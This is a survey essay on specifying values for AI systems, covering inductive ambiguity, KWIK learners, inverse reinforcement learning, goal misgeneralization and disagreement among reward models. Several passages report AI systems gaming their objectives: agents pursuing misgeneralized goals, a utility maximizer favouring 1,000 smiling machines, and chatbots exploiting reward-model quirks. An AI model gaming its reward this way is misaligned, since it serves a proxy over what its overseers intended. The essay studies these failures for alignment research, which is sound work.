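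Researchers disagree about how far the convergence extends. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the width and depth of networks distort common similarity scores. After correction, there was little evidence that whole representations converge, but the models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that models converge on which items are related, both among neighbors and across the whole representation, but much less on how far apart the items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for picking the best match among many layers can itself remove the evidence for global convergence, so they consider that question open.

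Models can also be similar for reasons other than having learned about the same world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On a standard measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. Training therefore made the models less alike, and much of their similarity comes from their shared architecture.

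If two models agree about which concepts are neighbors, a designer can use that agreement to locate a concept such as diamond in a new model. The agreement is less useful for finding the concept's boundaries, where cases like carbon-14 lie and where an agent maximizing a utility function may find its highest scores. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives some support to Soares's interest in multi-level models. In its theoretical account, languages share the upper-level rules that generate sentences but differ in the lower-level ones, and models represent both kinds of structure. A goal defined in terms of the shared upper level might still apply after the lower level changes.

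*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that whether models share a concept is separate from whether people can translate it into their own terms. Two machines might both have a concept that no person has. Sharing it would help carry a utility function from one machine's model to the next, but the designers would still have to express their goal correctly in the first model. Even if that model contained the right human concept, it might still be unclear which concept the designers meant.

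## Training data that fit more than one utility function

Designers usually teach a machine a concept through examples, but any finite set of examples fits several concepts. Soares called the errors that can result "unforeseen inductions". Suppose programmers label real cases of happy people as good and real cases of pointless suffering as bad. The rule they have in mind fits these labels, but so does the simpler rule that human-shaped things that look happy are good. A machine that learned the simpler rule might build animatronic figures. A few examples of smiling machines labeled bad would have prevented this, but the point may seem so obvious to programmers that they don't think to include them. Testing may also miss the error, because people who leave a feature out of the training set are likely to leave it out of the tests.

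Taylor and colleagues addressed the problem in 2016 under the name "inductive ambiguity identification", a term borrowed from Soares and Fallenstein. They wanted a machine to recognize when its training data don't settle a new case, and to ask a person only then.

### The tank story

Both papers illustrate the problem with the same story. In Soares's version, researchers train an algorithm to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It does well even on pictures they held back from training, but it fails on new ones. The photographer had taken the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy day, so the algorithm had learned to recognize brightness. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the algorithm has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones.

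The story of a neural network that was trained to spot tanks but learned some other difference between the photographs is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings that differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and what the network learned, and none can be traced to a primary source. When Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published the story in 1992, they called it a legend, and in their version the tanks appeared on the sunny day. The story likely began with a talk in the early 1960s about finding tanks in photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting after the talk that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no evidence that he was right, and the researchers he probably heard had already looked into ways of removing differences in brightness.

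Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a real case of this error. A classifier in his laboratory identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Someone had prepared the slides for each type on a different day, and the classifier was telling the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

### Three rules and a smiling machine

A machine could notice that its training data fit more than one utility function. For example, a learner might have three candidate rules for what is good. The shape rule requires a smile and a human shape, the brain rule requires a smile and a brain, and the combined rule requires a smile, a human shape and a brain. In the training data, the things with a human shape are exactly the things with a brain, so all three rules give the same answers.

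| Case | Label | Shape rule | Brain rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | good | good | good | good |
| Suffering person | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Smiling face on a mug | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Smiling, human-shaped machine without a brain | none | good | bad | bad |
| Smiling dog | none | bad | good | bad |

All three rules fit the labels, and more examples of the same kinds would not separate them. But the learner can apply each rule to the smiling machine, see that the results differ, and ask how to label it. If the answer is "bad", the learner discards the shape rule and never has to ask about such machines again. The two remaining rules still give different results for a smiling dog, so the learner will ask again if it meets one.

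An agent that can't ask for clarification, and averages over the rules as Dewey's value learner does, may choose badly. Suppose it can use the same resources either to make one person happy or to build 1,000 smiling machines. The happy person counts under every rule, so is worth 1. The machines count only under the shape rule, so if each of the three rules has a probability of one-third, they are worth about 333. The agent prefers the machines as long as the shape rule has a probability above one in a thousand. It chooses the case that the training data left open because one of the remaining rules rates that case so highly.

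### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave a formal definition of a learner that asks when it is unsure. A KWIK learner, named after the paper's title, starts with a hypothesis class H, a set of functions that includes the true one. Each round has three steps:

1. The environment presents an input, which may be the worst possible one for the learner.
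2. The learner either predicts the output or answers ⊥, which means "I don't know".
3. If the learner answered ⊥, it observes the true output, possibly with some random error.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the learner's predictions must be within ε of the true output. The number of times it answers ⊥ must also have a limit, which may depend on ε, δ and H.

If the class H is finite and the observations contain no errors, the learner can list all its hypotheses. It makes a prediction when the remaining hypotheses agree and answers ⊥ ("I don't know") when they don't. After each ⊥, the true output eliminates at least one hypothesis. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so the learner answers ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. With three rules, it does so at most twice.

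The limit is useful if designers know enough to keep the class small. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict when a fight will break out. One patron always starts a fight unless a certain other patron is there. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, and an owner who learned about each group separately might need to see them all. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

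Soares worried that a machine might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and ask about brains only after its programmers had lost interest. The KWIK limit doesn't rule this out, because it restricts the number of questions but not their order. If 20 features never varied among the good examples, and the learner knows that exactly one of them matters, it will ask at most 19 questions, but the one about brains could come last.

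If any combination of 20 features might matter, there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, or about a million. Li and colleagues note that with n features, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions to learn a rule that requires several features at once. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,000 questions for 20 features and a million for 40. At 100 questions a day, learning the rule would take about ten days with 20 features and nearly 29 years with 40.

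A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn the same rules much faster. If it answers "not good" whenever it is unsure, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes for n features, or 41 for 40 features. Each mistake is rejecting something good, which designers might tolerate more easily than accepting something that isn't good. But the learner improves only if someone notices what it has wrongly rejected and tells it.

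### When the right rule is missing

These guarantees assume that the true function is in the class. Suppose people also care about whether someone agreed to be made happy. None of the three rules includes consent, so all of them rate a forcibly drugged, smiling person as a good outcome. Because the rules agree, the learner does not ask. A KWIK learner must still limit its questions here, but its predictions no longer have to be accurate.

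Taylor and colleagues reviewed several other approaches to detecting ambiguity, each with its own weakness.

| Approach | How it detects ambiguity | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifiers | They keep probabilities over their variables, such as one for how much brightness matters | They can't be uncertain about a feature for which they have no variable |
| Neural networks | Randomly switching off units gives a rough measure of uncertainty | By default, they are often confident when they are wrong |
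| Active learning | It keeps all plausible hypotheses and requests labels that will rule some out | It usually assumes very simple hypotheses, or new cases from the same source as the training data |
| Conformal prediction | It gives a set of answers that includes the right one, say, 95% of the time | It needs a similar assumption about new cases, and even one error may be too many |
| Agnostic KWIK learning | It allows for some situations in which no hypothesis is correct | The number of labels can grow exponentially, even for linear rules |

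An active learner can choose its own questions. If one of 20 features matters, it can ask about a smiling figure that differs from the training examples in ten of those features. The answer rules out half the hypotheses, so the learner needs at most five questions instead of 19. But this doesn't help with consent, because the learner asks only about cases that divide the hypotheses it already has.

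The assumption that new cases will resemble the training data fails when the learner's own behavior changes what it encounters. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the Soviets learn of the tank classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. An agent that maximizes a learned utility function can run into the same problem without an opponent, because it searches for the outcomes with the highest scores, and these may be unlike anything its designers labeled.

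### Values and biases that fit the same behavior

Behavior can be as ambiguous as labels, because in inverse reinforcement learning many reward functions can make the same observed behavior optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. If every state brings the same reward, all behavior is optimal, so a constant reward function fits anything an agent does. The scale of the rewards makes no difference to behavior either. Amin and Singh call these cases representational unidentifiability and consider them largely superficial. They consider experimental unidentifiability more serious. It occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some environments, but not in the one observed.

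In one example, an agent in a grid takes the shortest path to square *x*, which passes through square *y*. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value *y* a little. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, it must value *y*, and the distances indicate how much.

An observer who can build any environment can recover the whole reward function, apart from its scale. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent is indifferent determines how good the state is. One environment can test many states at once, so with 100 states, about seven environments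 are enough to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains in the original assistance game, which involves only one task, and suggests combining the two approaches.

All this assumes that the agent acts optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that without this assumption, no amount of observation is enough to infer the agent's preferences. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

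Take the woman who sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation at a doughnut shop. Most people would say that she prefers the meal and has a weakness for nearby treats. Three other explanations fit her behavior equally well:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing in particular | Produces her behavior whatever the rewards are | 0 for every action |
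| She always wants exactly what she does | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the actions she takes, 0 for all others |
| She always wants to avoid what she does | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the actions she takes, 0 for all others |

Each explanation fits everything she does in every environment, so moving the doughnut shop won't help distinguish them. A machine with only her behavior as evidence can't rule out any reward function. Everitt and colleagues' worst-case result for rewards that may be corrupt anywhere therefore applies here too.

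When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can compute π from any planner and reward function that fit, by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn π into any of the three explanations in the table. If these steps add at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits more complex than the simplest explanation that fits. By a similar argument, replacing both the planner and the reward function with their opposites gives an explanation that is about as simple as the original.

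The strange explanations are therefore among the simplest, but this does not prove that the sensible one is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than a strange one, a prior like AIXI's makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. They can't prove the conjecture because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the problem by itself. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one that describes the sensible explanation with a single symbol.

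People nevertheless routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which nobody could learn from behavior alone. Evans and his colleagues make such an assumption when they treat the doughnut as a lapse. A machine would need some such assumptions before it could learn the rest from data.

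### How trained models resolve the ambiguity

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that trained agents can learn the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents could still play the game well, but they had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described a similar case in a language model. In every example they gave it, the model had to ask for missing numbers before solving a problem. When nothing was missing, it still asked a question.

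The closest current equivalent of the machine Soares imagined is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. The best reward models agree with people's recorded preferences 94% of the time on one standard test, RewardBench, and 84% of the time on its successor. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), which cites these figures, argues that reward modeling is still unsolved. Reward models give different scores to equally good answers, such as different correct names when someone asks for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, and chatbots can learn to exploit the differences. More generally, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains that a model can maximize an underspecified reward through any feature that correlates with the desired behavior. Some developers therefore score answers against a list of desirable properties, which reduces the ambiguity only for the properties on the list.

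In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only because of randomness in training, yet their scores for the same correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. This variation can serve as a warning, as can the disagreement between the three rules. In a toy simulation with three options, a policy that maximized uncertain scores did worse than random choice 39% of the time. A policy that moved less toward options with uncertain scores did worse than random choice only 0.15% of the time. However, the simulation gave this policy the exact uncertainty of each score, which a real developer would have to estimate.

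In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models on cases where the models disagreed. For every two models, they picked the ten pairs of answers on which the models' scores differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judged the resulting 450 cases. The best reward model agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%, though the worst had done markedly better on the successor to RewardBench.

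In these cases, when one of the two models agrees with the judge, the other usually doesn't, and the ten percentages average almost exactly 50%. They therefore don't measure how often a reward model is right in general. The judge's preferences may also differ from people's. Even so, the results show that reward models can do well on a fixed test and still disagree strongly with each other on other cases.

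Some of the disagreement comes from the language models that developers start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models and 54 variations of the question, those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships.

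Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed as they added data, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a striking gap, although their training method may have helped preserve it. The tests covered mainly one-word answers, so they don't show how much the gap matters in ordinary conversations. But they show that the comparisons left a question of values open, and that each model's earlier training settled it.

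Disagreement among reward models is of limited use as a warning, because models built on the same language model may share a bias and so agree when they are wrong. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that combining several reward models makes them more reliable in unfamiliar conditions but does not remove all the blind spots that a chatbot could exploit.

### Whether language models' knowledge of values is enough

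In 2015 Soares suggested that a machine with a good model of people might already have the data to infer that they care more about brains than about nearby breezes. The difficulty would be designing the machine to use this data correctly. Language models now have much of this knowledge, and researchers disagree about how far that solves the problem.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 solves a part of the alignment problem that researchers at MIRI had expected to be hard. This part is value identification, which means obtaining a function that gives people the value of any outcome and that they could, in theory, connect to a maximizer. A machine that merely understands human values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett stresses that he is not accusing the researchers of thinking that AI would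 fail to understand those values. According to him, Yudkowsky had expected value identification to be difficult mainly because human values are complex. But by 2023, GPT-4 would openly tell people which outcomes were good or bad, and Barnett thought its judgments were nearly as reliable as an average person's.

Some replies denied that the early arguments had depended on this. They held that the hard part had always been getting a machine to act on human values, and that a capable system would naturally do well on ethical questions. Others accepted that expectations had changed, because extracting even approximate human values in a convenient form had once seemed impossible. Another objection was that a rough specification may be enough for everyday requests but not for a powerful optimizer, because stronger optimization requires a more exact goal. Barnett doubts that surviving advanced AI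 requires a function that captures everything humanity would want on reflection.

The 2015 paper gives some support to both sides. Like Bostrom, Soares thought that a system could understand what people intended without acting on it, which supports the first group of replies. But he also listed detecting ambiguities as an open problem, and language models have made part of it easier. A designer could now ask one which features a training set leaves out, and it would probably mention brains well before wind patterns.

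The results on reward models are evidence against using this knowledge directly as a utility function. Developers build reward models from language models, so they start with much the same knowledge, yet they rank the same answers differently. These differences may do little harm when a person asks for advice and can question the answer. They matter more when a system searches for the outcome with the highest score, because a single error could make 1,000 smiling machines score higher than a happy person.

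Language models could also supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary, because their training text includes people's judgments about one another's wishes and mistakes. Designers would still have to decide whether to treat those judgments as evidence about values or only as more behavior to predict, and whose judgments to use, since people in different cultures explain the same behavior differently. People's assessments of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.
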